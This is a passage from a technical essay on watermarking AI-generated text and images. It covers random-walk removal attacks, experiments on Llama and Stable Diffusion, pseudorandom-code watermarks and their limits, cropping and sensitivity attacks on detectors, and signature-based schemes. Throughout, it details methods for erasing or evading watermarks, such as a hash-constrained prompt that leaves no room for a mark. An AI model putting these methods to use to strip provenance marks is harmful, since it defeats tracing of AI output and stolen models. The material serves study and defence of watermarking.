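| 500 | fewer than 1 | 0.04 |

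The walk takes about 519 steps on average to reach every place, after which the essay's words are independent of the original. It mixes quickly even though it visits almost none of the $2^{100}$ essays, and it lowers the average score to a threshold of 4 long before it mixes.

Connectedness fails if some changes can only be made by passing through unacceptable versions. Suppose the essay can also vary in ten larger ways, such as its thesis or its main example, with two options each, and that changing any of these a few words at a time makes it incoherent. The graph then splits into 1,024 disconnected parts. If the key determines which part the model writes in, the false positive rate is about one in 1,000, and the walk never leaves the marked part.

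If crossing is possible but rare, the walk mixes slowly. With two equal islands and a one in 10,000 chance of crossing at each step, the walk has only a 9% chance of being on the other island after 1,000 steps. The general bound on the mixing time is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that $\pi$ gives to any answer, and $g$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of step probabilities. For the two islands, $1/(1-g)$ is about 5,000. For real text, nobody can compute $g$, because the table has a row for every acceptable answer.

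Zhang and colleagues argue that their assumption is reasonable wherever watermarking is possible, since a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from. But the attack requires those answers to be connected by small steps, which watermarking does not.

### The experiments on text and images

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, which continued news articles for about 200 tokens under each of three watermarks. A weaker model, T5-XL, replaced about six words at a time. The main quality oracle was a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. GPT-3.5 checked for errors that the reward model missed.

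| Scheme | $z$ before | $z$ after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram (a green list that never changes) | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP (keeps the model's output distribution) | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared each attacked text with the original. A comparison scored +1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the attacked text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. The averages suggest little loss of quality, but slight preferences count as zero and the table covers only texts from which the attack removed the watermark.

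When T5 wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. The walk therefore did more than replace Llama's writing with T5's, and its quality checks were essential.

The final scores are near 1.6 partly because the attack stopped once $z$ fell below 1.645, a level that about 5% of unmarked texts exceed. Stopping this way requires the detector's score, which the theorem does not assume the attacker can see. For attackers without it, Zhang and colleagues suggest continuing until most of the words have changed, for example 70% in a text of 500 tokens.

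In one sports article, $z$ fell from 7.3 to 2.8 after 15 accepted changes. GPT-4 rated the two versions equal, although in the new one a player drives to Indianapolis on Interstate 35, which does not go there. After the attack, an exam essay about whether beginners contribute more than experts included the claim that "the beginner is king". A careless reader might accept these texts, but a teacher or editor would probably mark them down.

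A version for images repainted small squares and raised the average p-value, the chance that an unmarked image would show a signal at least as strong, from below 0.00002 to 0.06 for one watermark and 0.21 for another. The repainting model was not much weaker than the models under attack. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) found this design slow and inefficient. They instead rebuilt each patch with an image compressor and checked how closely the pixels matched the marked image. This worked much better with a fraction of the computation, but the attack can no longer move to a different picture of equal quality.

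### A prompt that leaves no room for a mark

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more than owners as models improve, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has $N$ good answers. The attacker adds a condition based on a hash function $h$, which turns any text into a random-looking number below $2^{256}$. The answer must satisfy

$$h(y) < \frac{2^{256}}{N}.$$

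Each good answer meets the condition with probability $1/N$, so on average one does. When exactly one answer qualifies, a model that obeys has no choice of output and so cannot embed a mark. Each attempt has about a 37% chance that no answer qualifies and a 26% chance that more than one does. The attacker can try again with a different random string added to the hash's input, and can estimate $N$ by tightening the condition until the model fails to meet it.

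In November 2023, models could not compute even simple hash functions. A current model that can run code can compute any standard hash exactly, but it still has to find an answer that qualifies. For a cryptographic hash, the best known method is to try about $N$ answers. In the toy essay, $N = 2^{100}$, so a computer trying a billion versions a second would need about 40 trillion years. The model could meet a condition that one version in a million satisfies, but this would use up only 20 of the essay's 100 binary choices.

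A simpler hash can make the search easy. If the condition consists of 100 linear equations in the word choices, a short program can solve them in about a million steps. The model could write two options for each of the 100 places, run the program and copy out the solution. It would have no freedom at those places, though it could still hide a mark in the rest of the essay or in the options it offers. The hash also becomes unnecessary, because the program could choose between the options at random.

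### Whether real walks forget where they started

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions on texts of about 650 words written by Llama 3.1 70B. They used the green-list scheme and two others, SIR and Adaptive, that account for the meaning of the preceding text. Their seven perturbation methods ranged from replacing one word to rewriting the whole document.

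Researchers tested mixing by starting a random walk from one of two answers to the same prompt and asking a language model which answer each later text came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 70B identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o identified it in 49 of the remaining 53, and o3-mini in the last four. In a harder set of 54 tests, with very similar starting answers and 500 sentence rewrites, the three models together again traced every text. After 108 rewrites, one essay on space exploration still mentioned a Moon landing by 2024 and the isotope helium-3, both of which were in the original.

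These results are strong evidence that the walks did not fully mix, but a text can remain traceable after losing its watermark. After 130 steps, the toy essay still shares about 64 of its 100 word choices with the original, compared with 50 for an unrelated version, yet its average $z$ is only 1.6. The same happened in the experiments. For one scheme, 150 steps of sentence rewriting lowered the average detection score from 5.3 to 0.5 and brought 75% of texts below the cutoff, although this kind of walk left every text traceable. (Two of the paper's tables disagree on whether this scheme was SIR or the green list.)

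Slow mixing therefore undermines the claim that the theorem covers every scheme, including ones not yet invented. An owner could try to put the mark in whatever the walk changes last, such as a story's plot or the order of an argument. Slow mixing does not protect marks in word choice, which a walk can erase much sooner.

### How reliable the judges are

The second assumption is that the attacker can recognise a good answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between attacked texts and their originals, and tested how well automatic judges agreed with them. The best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. The cheaper reward model that guided the attacks did worse. People thought that about a third of the test edits it approved had made the text worse.

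On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. Volunteers reviewed up to 20 successes for each combination of watermark and method, and judged about 40% of them to be as good as the original. Counting only those reduces the average success rate to 10.5%.

This average understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because it includes methods that hardly ever work. An attacker who used the best method for each scheme would have succeeded in about 49%, 23% and 18% of cases after human review. The cutoff was also strict on attackers, since about 2.3% of unmarked texts would exceed it. A detector that has to avoid false accusations would need a higher cutoff, which would let more attacked texts through.

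Differences in the walks may explain part of the gap between the two papers' results. Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 replacements of about six words each for the green-list scheme and 300 for the other two, in texts of roughly 150 words. The comparable walks in the later paper had 250 steps for texts more than four times as long.

The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the 77% figure is probably too low for an attacker today. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain the attack. Measuring the improvement would require running newer judges on the same human comparisons.

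Recent attacks often avoid step-by-step judging by rewriting the whole text with another model. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that neural paraphrasing was the most effective way to remove marks while keeping the required quality. *Chainwash* (2026) describes an attack in which the user asks an ordinary language model to rewrite a marked text and then rewrite each result, without access to the key or the detector. These attacks matter most when the rewriting model is weaker than the marked one, because an attacker with an equally good model could ask it for a fresh answer instead.

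Nobody outside the companies that run the largest deployed systems can yet measure how well such attacks work on them. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note that Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, which fits the published tests of similar schemes. They also describe a removal tool that received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, with no published evidence that it worked.

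For computer code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality oracle is impossible, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it does what the prompt asked. But an attacker does not need a universal oracle. Renaming variables or reordering independent instructions preserves a program's behaviour, so these edits need no check, and ordinary tests can catch many of the mistakes that other edits introduce. Code may also contain little detectable watermark to remove. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on code from two open models, detection was close to chance.

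### From outputs to stolen models

A thief who runs a stolen language model as a service could apply the random walk to every answer before sending it to a customer. This leaves any mark in the weights intact but hides its effect on the text. The walk is slow, however. In the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues, each sentence rewrite took about 0.94 seconds, so 150 steps would add more than two minutes to each answer. A single paraphrase would be faster.

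The thief also has to remove more of the mark than a student with one essay, because the owner can combine evidence from many answers. If 100 answers of equal length have an average $z$ of 1.6, their combined score is $1.6 \times \sqrt{100} = 16$. In the toy example, reducing the combined score of 100 essays to 1.6 takes about 360 steps per essay, compared with 130 for a single essay. For 10,000 essays it takes about 590 steps per essay, which is more than the average time needed to reach every word. Slow mixing is therefore a much greater obstacle for someone who runs a stolen model at scale than for the student.

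The random walk doesn't work for filtering a classifier's answers, because an image usually has one correct label and so there is no large graph to walk on. The thief would instead have to use a second classifier to overrule trigger labels.

An attacker could instead walk over the weights. Each point of the graph would be an acceptable model, each step would change the weights slightly, and the judge would be a set of test questions. The false positive condition carries over easily if the owner picks the key at random, because any fixed network will match about half of a random string of bits. To apply the theorem, someone would still have to prove four things:

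- The attacker can measure a model's quality cheaply, including on rare tasks that an ordinary test set may miss.
- Random changes preserve quality often enough, and the procedure that makes them does not depend on the key. Repairing the model with text from the marked original could violate this, because students can inherit a text watermark.
- Small steps connect the acceptable models without passing through bad ones.
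- The walk mixes with less computation than training a new model would take.

The last condition is demanding because every step requires a test of the whole model. In a network with 11 million weights, a walk that changed one random weight at a time would need about 185 million steps just to reach every weight. Changing all the weights together takes fewer steps, but larger changes are more likely to damage the model.

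A proof of all four conditions would also show that trigger sets are not persistent in the sense of Adi and colleagues, because the walk would beat retraining only when it starts from a good model. But slow mixing would not prove that a weight watermark is safe, since an attacker might erase the mark long before the walk becomes independent of the rest of the original model.

The proof is easy for one kind of step, a uniformly random shuffle of a hidden layer's neurons. A single shuffle makes their order independent of the starting order, but it doesn't affect a watermark in the function the network computes.

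## Output watermarks built from pseudorandom codes

The random walk removes an output watermark by making many changes. Cryptographers have designed output watermarks that provably survive fewer changes. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built the first one that is undetectable and also tolerates errors in a constant fraction of the text. Undetectable means that no efficient test can distinguish marked text from the model's ordinary text without the key.

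The main tool for these watermarks is a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy, but the redundancy forms a pattern that anyone can see. The codewords of a pseudorandom code look random to anyone without the secret key, while the key holder can recognise a codeword even after many of its bits have been changed. A watermark needs only one message ("this is marked"), so the detector just has to distinguish damaged codewords from unrelated strings.

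### Secret checks on a few bits

Christ and Gunn hide the pattern in parity checks. A check names $t$ positions in a string of $n$ bits, and it holds if an even number of those bits are 1. The secret key is a list of $r$ random checks, with $r$ smaller than $n$. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The owner generates a random matrix $G$ whose columns satisfy every check on the list. Combining any of the columns by XOR gives another string that satisfies them all.
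2. To make a codeword, the owner combines a random selection of columns and flips each bit with a fixed probability.
3. The owner XORs the result with a random string, the pad, which is the same for every codeword.
4. The detector XORs the suspect string with the pad and counts how many checks hold.

Without the flips in step 2, anyone with enough codewords could work out the checks by linear algebra. A string of zeros satisfies every check whatever the key, so a detector without the pad would always wrongly flag it. With a random pad and linearly independent checks, each check on any fixed unmarked string passes with probability exactly 1/2, independently of the others. The green-list test assumes this kind of independence but doesn't guarantee it.

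### How many checks detection needs

Suppose that each bit of a codeword ends up flipped with probability $p$, independently of the others. A check still holds if an even number of its $t$ bits have flipped. Give each bit the value −1 if it has flipped and +1 if it has not, so that its average value is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. The product of the $t$ values is +1 after an even number of flips and −1 after an odd number, and its average is $(1-2p)^t$. That average equals the probability of an even number minus the probability of an odd number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

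$$\Pr[\text{check holds}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2p)^t}{2}.$$

With $r$ checks, the expected count exceeds $r/2$ by $r(1-2p)^t/2$. Dividing this excess by $\sqrt{r}/2$, the standard deviation for an unmarked string, gives an average score of $z = \sqrt{r}\,(1-2p)^t$.

If 20% of the bits have flipped, a three-bit check holds 60.8% of the time, and 343 checks give $z = 4$. An eight-bit check holds only 50.8% of the time, so the detector needs about 57,000 of them to reach the same $z$. Because there are fewer checks than bits, the codeword must then be at least about 57,000 bits long.

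Short checks make detection easier, but they also make the key easier to find. An attacker who has collected many codewords can try every set of $t$ positions and see which sets have an even number of 1s (or an odd number, depending on the pad) more often than chance. The table shows the trade-off for a codeword of 16,384 bits with about as many checks.

| Bits per check | Possible checks | Highest error rate for an average $z$ of 4 |
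|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7 \times 10^{11}$ | 34% |
| 8 | $1 \times 10^{29}$ | 18% |
| 14 | $1 \times 10^{48}$ | 11% |

Christ and Gunn let $t$ grow in proportion to $\log n$, because an efficient attacker could search all possible checks if $t$ stayed fixed, and the detector would fail at a constant error rate if $t$ grew any faster. Their detection threshold is $2r^{1/4}$ standard deviations, which makes the false positive rate negligible as codewords get longer.

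Practical schemes may give up much of this secrecy. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that the most robust version of an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song uses checks of only three bits each, so an attacker can recover the key by trying every possible check. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) estimates how much computation attacks need at specific parameter sizes and describes attacks on real watermarking schemes.

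### The hardness assumptions

The codewords look random if learning parity with noise (LPN), the binary version of learning with errors, is hard. The problem is to decide whether a string is a noisy combination of the columns of a given random matrix or just random bits. The matrix $G$ is not quite random, because its columns satisfy the secret checks. Christ and Gunn handle this in two ways, each with its own set of assumptions, and their result holds if either set is true.

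One way is to give $G$ only about $\log^2 n$ columns. Its distribution is then so close to random that even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing about the checks from it. But with so few columns, an attacker could try every selection of them in roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps. The proof therefore relies on a stronger form of LPN, in which solving a problem of size $n$ takes more than $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ steps.

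With more columns, ordinary LPN is enough, but the proof also needs the planted XOR assumption, which states that no efficient algorithm can tell a random matrix from one whose columns all satisfy a single secret $t$-bit check. Researchers have studied this problem less than LPN. An anonymous reviewer noticed that an earlier version of the paper relied on the assumption at a matrix size where it is false, and Christ and Gunn repaired the proof by using smaller matrices.

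### Steering the model's choices

To watermark a response, the sampler generates a fresh codeword and uses the codeword's bits in place of some of its random numbers. In the simplest case, the model writes only 0s and 1s. Let $a$ be the probability the model gives to the next token being 1, and suppose $a$ is at most one half. If the next bit of the codeword is 1, the sampler outputs 1 with probability $2a$ and 0 otherwise. If the bit is 0, it outputs 0. When $a$ is above one half, 0 and 1 swap roles.

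The codeword bit looks like a fair coin flip, so the token is 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2} \times 2a = a$, the same as without a watermark. Anyone who could tell watermarked responses from unwatermarked ones, even after many queries, could also tell codewords from random strings, which the hardness assumptions rule out. The watermark therefore cannot noticeably lower any efficiently computable measure of quality.

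The text is a copy of the codeword with errors, so the detector can run the checks on it directly. Errors are more common when the model strongly favors one of the two possible tokens. A token differs from its codeword bit with probability $\frac{1}{2} - a$, where $a$ is the probability of the less likely token. This error rate is zero when both tokens are equally likely, 20% when $a = 0.3$, and 49% when $a = 0.01$.

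An attacker's changes add to this damage. If the rarer option has an average probability of 25%, the text starts with 25% errors, and about 1,000 three-bit checks give $z = 4$. If the attacker then flips 20% of the bits at random, the total error rate is 35% and the detector needs about 22,000 checks. If the rarer option averages only 5%, it needs 16 million checks before anyone has attacked the text at all. (These figures leave out the owner's deliberate flips, which raise them further.)

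### Low-entropy text

Entropy measures how much choice the model had. A token that the model gave probability 1/2 has one bit of entropy, one with probability 1/8 has three, and one with probability 1 has none. According to Christ and colleagues, realistic text has only about one bit per word.

That is too little entropy for a simple extension of the binary scheme. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 bits per token to write in binary, and most of those bits would offer almost no choice. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) note in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the entropy each token needs therefore grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Christ and Gunn suggested a better encoding that puts most of the choice into each token's first bit, but the encoder has to know in advance roughly how often the model will use each token.

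Mazor and colleagues remove this dependence on vocabulary size. Their scheme requires only that a constant share of the tokens in a long enough passage carry one bit of entropy each. If the stronger form of LPN holds, the watermark survives random substitutions of any share of tokens below one half. The attacker chooses a replacement for each token in advance, such as a synonym or a blank, but the tokens to be replaced are selected at random.

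Deletions are harder. The version that handles them assumes that mismatches between the text and the codeword are random, which Mazor and colleagues concede is unrealistic for most natural language, because neighbouring words depend on each other.

### From random errors to chosen edits

Christ and Gunn's code has a stronger robustness guarantee than their watermark. The code survives flips in a fixed share of its bits, below one half, even if an attacker without the key chooses which bits to flip. The theorem for the watermark covers only random flips. An attacker could target the words where the model had a real choice, which carry most of the watermark's signal.

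Deleting one bit shifts every later bit, so the checks read the wrong positions, just as deleted sound samples misaligned the music detectors. To handle deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority matches it. A random block of $T$ bits usually has about $\sqrt{T}$ more of one symbol than the other, so its majority often survives random deletions and flips. The text must be much longer, though, because each bit of an $n$-bit codeword becomes a block of more than $n$ bits. A codeword of 1,000 bits grows to over a million.

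This version can resist an attack that defeats older undetectable schemes. In this attack, a user asks the model to insert emojis at random places in its answer and then deletes them. The older schemes choose each token using a hash of the preceding ones, so they need unbroken runs of the original text. The proof for the new scheme assumes that the text has high entropy and repeats few words.

Two papers from 2024 strengthened these guarantees. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues adapted the original code to withstand attackers who can query the encoder and the detector. Golowich and Moitra designed a code that survives insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an attacker, even if these affect almost all symbols. Each symbol records its position in an underlying binary code, so the detector can still place it after others have been deleted. This requires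 an alphabet that grows with the security parameter, and a watermark based on the code needs far more entropy per word than real text has.

All these codes hide a pattern involving about $\log n$ bits, so an attacker can find it in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. Christ and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding an ordinary error-correcting code. The owner secretly shuffles the positions of its codewords and relabels the symbols at each position, then adds random errors. To detect a mark, the owner undoes the shuffling and relabelling and runs the code's usual decoder. The permuted codes conjecture states that these scrambled codewords look random. Christ and colleagues think that distinguishing them from random strings may take $2^{n^c}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, which is far more than $n^{\log n}$ for large $n$.

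The resulting binary code survives a constant fraction of edits, even if the attacker knows the key and has unlimited computing power. In the earlier codes, the surplus of satisfied checks may be only a few percent, and an attacker who knows the checks can destroy it by flipping relatively few bits.

However, the new watermark tolerates only a small proportion of edits. For text with entropy $\alpha$ per token, the guaranteed proportion is about $\alpha^7$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $\alpha = 0.5$ this is roughly one edit in 128 tokens, and halving the entropy divides it by another 128. The conjecture is also new. It follows from an older conjecture about "permuted puzzles", but Christ and colleagues found an efficient attack on Reed–Solomon codes when they left out the relabelling. The edit-robust construction uses Reed–Solomon codes.

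Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, returned to Christ and Gunn's assumptions and built a binary code that survives edits chosen by an attacker. With constant probability, their random mapping turns $k$ edits into at most about $k^2$ substitutions. For a codeword of $n$ bits, the number of edits must stay below $n^{1-c}$ for some constant $c > 0$, so the share of bits that can be edited shrinks as the text grows. With $c = 1/2$, a codeword of a million bits could survive about 1,000 edits, or 0.1%.

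| Code | Changes it survives | Who chooses them | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Substitutions, any share below 1/2 | Attacker without the key | Binary |
| Christ and Gunn, majority version | Flips below 1/2 and deletions below 1 | Chance | Binary |
| Golowich and Moitra | Edits to nearly all symbols | Attacker without the key | Grows with security |
| Christ and colleagues | Edits, a small constant share | Attacker with the key | Binary |
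| Huang and colleagues | Edits, a shrinking share | Attacker without the key | Binary |

### Why one half is the limit

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no code can raise the limit of one half for binary substitutions, so no scheme can guarantee that a watermark survives an attacker who may change slightly more than half of the bits. The proof needs no hardness assumption. An attacker can replace every bit of a codeword with a coin toss, which changes about half of the bits and makes the string completely random and independent of the key. A detector with a low false positive rate must treat that string as unmarked.

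With an alphabet of $q$ symbols, a random replacement differs from the original with probability $1 - 1/q$, so the limit on the share of symbols changed is also $1 - 1/q$. This is why a code with a large alphabet can survive changes to nearly all of its symbols. Accepting more false positives does not help much, because a detector that flags up to half of all random strings would still miss about half of the attacked codewords.

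This limit can also be reached. Francati and colleagues describe a simple scheme that uses the key itself as the codeword and flags any string close enough to it. With 1,000 bits, an unrelated string differs from the key in about 500 places, with a standard deviation of 16. A detector that flags strings with at most 437 differences has a false positive rate of about one in 30,000 and tolerates changes to 43% of the bits. Reusing one codeword would make the watermark easy to notice, but Christ and Gunn's code approaches the same limit with codewords that look random.

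For text, the size of the vocabulary makes the general formula misleading. With 100,000 tokens, $1 - 1/q$ is 99.999%, but replacing words at random would ruin the text long before an attacker had changed that many. Mazor and colleagues give a more useful example, in which the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every position. An attacker who changes at most half of the tokens can reach half of all possible texts, and a detector with a low false positive rate cannot flag most of those.

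### Cropping and resizing an image

Francati and colleagues also looked for an ordinary edit that reaches the limit. They tested the image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which turns a grid of 16,384 random numbers into a picture. The watermark sets the signs of these numbers according to a codeword without changing their magnitudes. The detector estimates the numbers from the picture and gets about 90% of the signs right if the picture hasn't been edited.

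Noise, blur and colour changes never raised the error rate above 26%. Heavy JPEG compression raised it to 32%, but the watermark was still detectable. The researchers then cropped 15 pixels from each side of a 512 × 512 picture and stretched it back to its original size. The picture looked almost the same, but in more than 1,000 tests the error rate was close to 50%, and the decoder failed every time.

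The decoder that Francati and colleagues tested tries to recover the whole codeword. Gunn, Zhao and Song also have a simpler detector, which Francati and colleagues describe as more reliable, but the formula for parity checks suggests that it would fail too. In one example, where 48.07% of the signs had flipped, the average score would be below 0.01 even with 16,384 three-bit checks.

A weak signal remained. For an unrelated picture, the expected share of mismatched signs would be 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, so 48.07% is nearly five standard deviations below chance. An owner who had stored the watermarked picture's codeword could still have detected the mark.

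The owner might also be able to reverse the attack. Cropping the picture and filling the border with black, without stretching it, flipped only 16.7% of the signs, and shrinking and re-enlarging a picture flipped 12.1%. The crop therefore seems to work mainly by misaligning the picture with the detector's grid, like the small distortions that defeated older image watermarks. A detector could try many crop sizes, each time shrinking the picture to fit and restoring a black border, and would probably find the mark. If the scheme's false positive rate is very low, the detector could make thousands of attempts and still rarely flag an unmarked picture.

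### Bounded changes and stolen weights

These guarantees are consistent with the random-walk theorem because they cover only a bounded number of changes. The theorem's attacker can make any number of changes that preserve quality. In the toy example with 100 pairs of synonyms, once the walk has re-chosen every word, the essay is as good as before but differs from the original in about 50 places, which is the coding limit.

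A watermark built from a pseudorandom code also gives no protection against someone who has the model's weights. Like any watermark applied by the sampling software, it disappears when a thief samples from the model without that software.

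## Attacks that query the detector, and publicly checkable watermarks

Most guarantees for pseudorandom codes assume that the attacker never sees the detector's output. An attacker who can submit files and see the results can often work out what the detector checks for, even if each result is only a yes or a no.

Researchers have known this since the 1990s, when Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz introduced the sensitivity attack. Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk then published *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), which asked whether someone could deduce the secret from a detector that the public can use but not inspect, and how much work that would take.

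### The sensitivity attack in three dimensions

Suppose a signal has three samples and the secret is $w = (2, -1, 2)$. The detector multiplies each sample by the matching entry of $w$, adds up the products, and flags any signal that scores above 18. The attacker has the marked signal $(10, 4, 10)$, which scores 36. They know the method but not $w$ or the threshold.

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker fades the signal towards silence and repeatedly halves the gap between the quietest version that the detector flags and the loudest that it does not. The search ends at half volume, because $(5, 2, 5)$ scores exactly 18.
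2. **Probe each coordinate.** The attacker adds 2 to the first sample and finds that lowering the third by 2 brings the signal back to the boundary. After adding 2 to the second sample instead, they have to raise the third by 1.
3. **Recover the direction.** The first sample therefore counts as much as the third, and the second counts half as much with the opposite sign. This gives $w$, up to its length.
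4. **Subtract it.** The attacker returns to the original and subtracts growing multiples of $(2, -1, 2)$. At twice that vector the signal is $(6, 6, 6)$, which scores 18 and escapes detection.

No shorter change would have worked. The advantage over random noise is small in three dimensions but grows with the number of samples $n$, because only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a random change's length lies along $w$. With 10,000 samples, noise has to be about 100 times as long.

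The attack takes about $10n$ queries, because each of the $n$ coordinates needs its own search and ten queries narrow a range to about a thousandth of its width. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, count queries the same way in their model, multiplying the steps per search by a number of measurements proportional to $n$. An attacker cannot do much better in general, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and $w$ contains $n$ unknown numbers.

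### The BOWS contests

The first Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS), which opened in December 2005, gave contestants three watermarked greyscale pictures and access to an online detector. They had to remove the watermarks while keeping the picture quality above 30 decibels, on a scale where an increase of 20 decibels means the changes are one tenth as large. The organisers kept the algorithm secret for the first three months.

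The winners of that phase used the detector to identify the algorithm. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, describe submitting pictures so badly damaged that no ordinary mark should have survived. When the detector still found the mark, they knew that detection did not depend on whatever they had destroyed. They worked out that the mark used 12 frequency components in each 8 × 8 block of pixels. They estimate that a person needs only dozens of queries for this kind of analysis. They then removed the marks by amplifying a handful of components, leaving the pictures with an average quality of 39.22 decibels.

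After the organisers published the algorithm, Andreas Westfeld won the second phase of the BOWS contest with a sensitivity attack. Westfeld (2006) explains in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* that the first attempt gave contradictory answers. In one test of 4,096 components, changing any one of 308 removed the mark whether Westfeld raised or lowered it, which is impossible if the detector's boundary is flat. Westfeld suspected that the detector's decoder was in effect randomising the boundary.

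Westfeld avoided the problem with a modified attack that first found a few large changes that removed the mark, then looked for further components that would allow all the changes to shrink. After about 100,000 queries per picture, the quality was between 57 and 61 decibels. About 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and none had changed by more than 4 grey levels out of 255. Removing the marks with random noise took changes roughly 100 times as large.

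The organisers initially allowed 40 queries a day from each internet address. At that rate, 100,000 queries would take almost seven years. They later raised the limit to 5,000 and then lowered it to 3,000, at which 100,000 queries would take about a month.

A second contest ran from July 2007 to April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*. Its watermark, *Broken Arrows*, had detection regions with randomised shapes. For one stage, the organisers lifted the limit of 30 queries a day to allow sensitivity attacks. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) describes a way around the countermeasures.

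### Knowing when to stop

An attacker who wants only one clean file needs far fewer queries. In the toy essay with 100 pairs of synonyms, the average score falls below the threshold after about 40 steps of the random walk. An attacker with a detector can check every ten steps and stop at the first success. Without one, the attacker might continue for 500 steps to be safe, and with real text every extra step risks another mistake.

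Access to the detector also makes unreliable attacks useful. If an attack works one time in 20, an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs the detector to find out which attempt succeeded.

A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2006) therefore argued that watermarks work best when the public has no device that contains the detector. Publishing the detector is even riskier for many newer image watermarks. Gesny and Giboulot point out that modern neural detectors have no secret key, so anyone who has the detector can easily erase the mark or copy it onto other images.

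### A public key stops forgers, not removers

In 2023, Fairoze and colleagues proposed a text watermark that anyone can check, using digital signatures. The model writes an opening passage, and the owner signs it with a secret key. The sampling code then hides the signature in the following text by resampling each short block until a public hash of the block matches the next bit of the signature. Anyone can hash the blocks to recover the signature, then check it against the opening with the owner's public key.

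Nobody can forge this mark without the signing key, but it tolerates little editing. The guarantee requires at least one unaltered stretch long enough to contain an opening and its signature. Error correction can repair some damage to the signature, but changing one word of an opening invalidates its signature. An attacker can therefore remove the mark by changing a word in every opening, and can use the public key to confirm that the mark is gone.

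Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, make the signature tolerate some changes. The owner signs a property-preserving hash of the passage instead of the passage itself. This hash is a short summary that lets anyone check whether two passages differ in at most $t$ bits. The text after the passage carries the hash and its signature. To check an edited passage, the verifier confirms that the signature on the hash is valid and that the edited passage is within $t$ bits of the original.

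The designer chooses $t$, but a larger $t$ requires a longer hash. Lin and colleagues show that every hash of this kind also reveals which bits differ, so it must be long enough to distinguish all the allowed patterns of change. For a passage of 10,000 bits, the hash needs at least about 800 bits if $t$ is 100 and 4,700 if $t$ is 1,000. The model must have enough freedom in its choice of words to hide the whole hash. The scheme also covers only substitutions, not insertions or deletions.

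Their definition requires that, except with negligible probability, the detector flags an attacker's text if and only if it is close to an output the attacker has seen. The "if" direction gives robustness, and the "only if" direction gives unforgeability, which prevents someone from framing the owner by putting the mark on harmful text the model never wrote. The "only if" direction also guarantees that an attacker who changes the text enough will remove the mark, because the detector must then reject the text, and an attacker with the public key can tell exactly when this happens.

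### Hiding the boundary of an image watermark

Even without access to the detector, an attacker may find out where its boundary lies. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, showed this for the image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song, which sets the signs of the 16,384 random numbers from which image generation starts (the latent). In their removal game, the attacker can request any number of marked latents. The attacker then receives a new one, $s$, and wins by moving it at most a distance $\varepsilon$ to a point that the detector does not flag.

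The attacker does not know the codeword, but does know that the detector reads only signs. The cheapest signs to flip belong to the numbers closest to zero, so the attacker flips those. The result still looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, which the model needs to produce a good picture. Noise of length $\varepsilon$ added to $d$ numbers flips a much smaller share of the signs, on average

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

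To flip 5% of the signs, noise must have a length of about 20, compared with about 2 for the targeted attack. The paper reports a ratio of 15, but its own table agrees with the ratio of 10 calculated here. The targeted attack's advantage shrinks if the attacker has to flip more signs. For 30%, the lengths are about 176 and 31.

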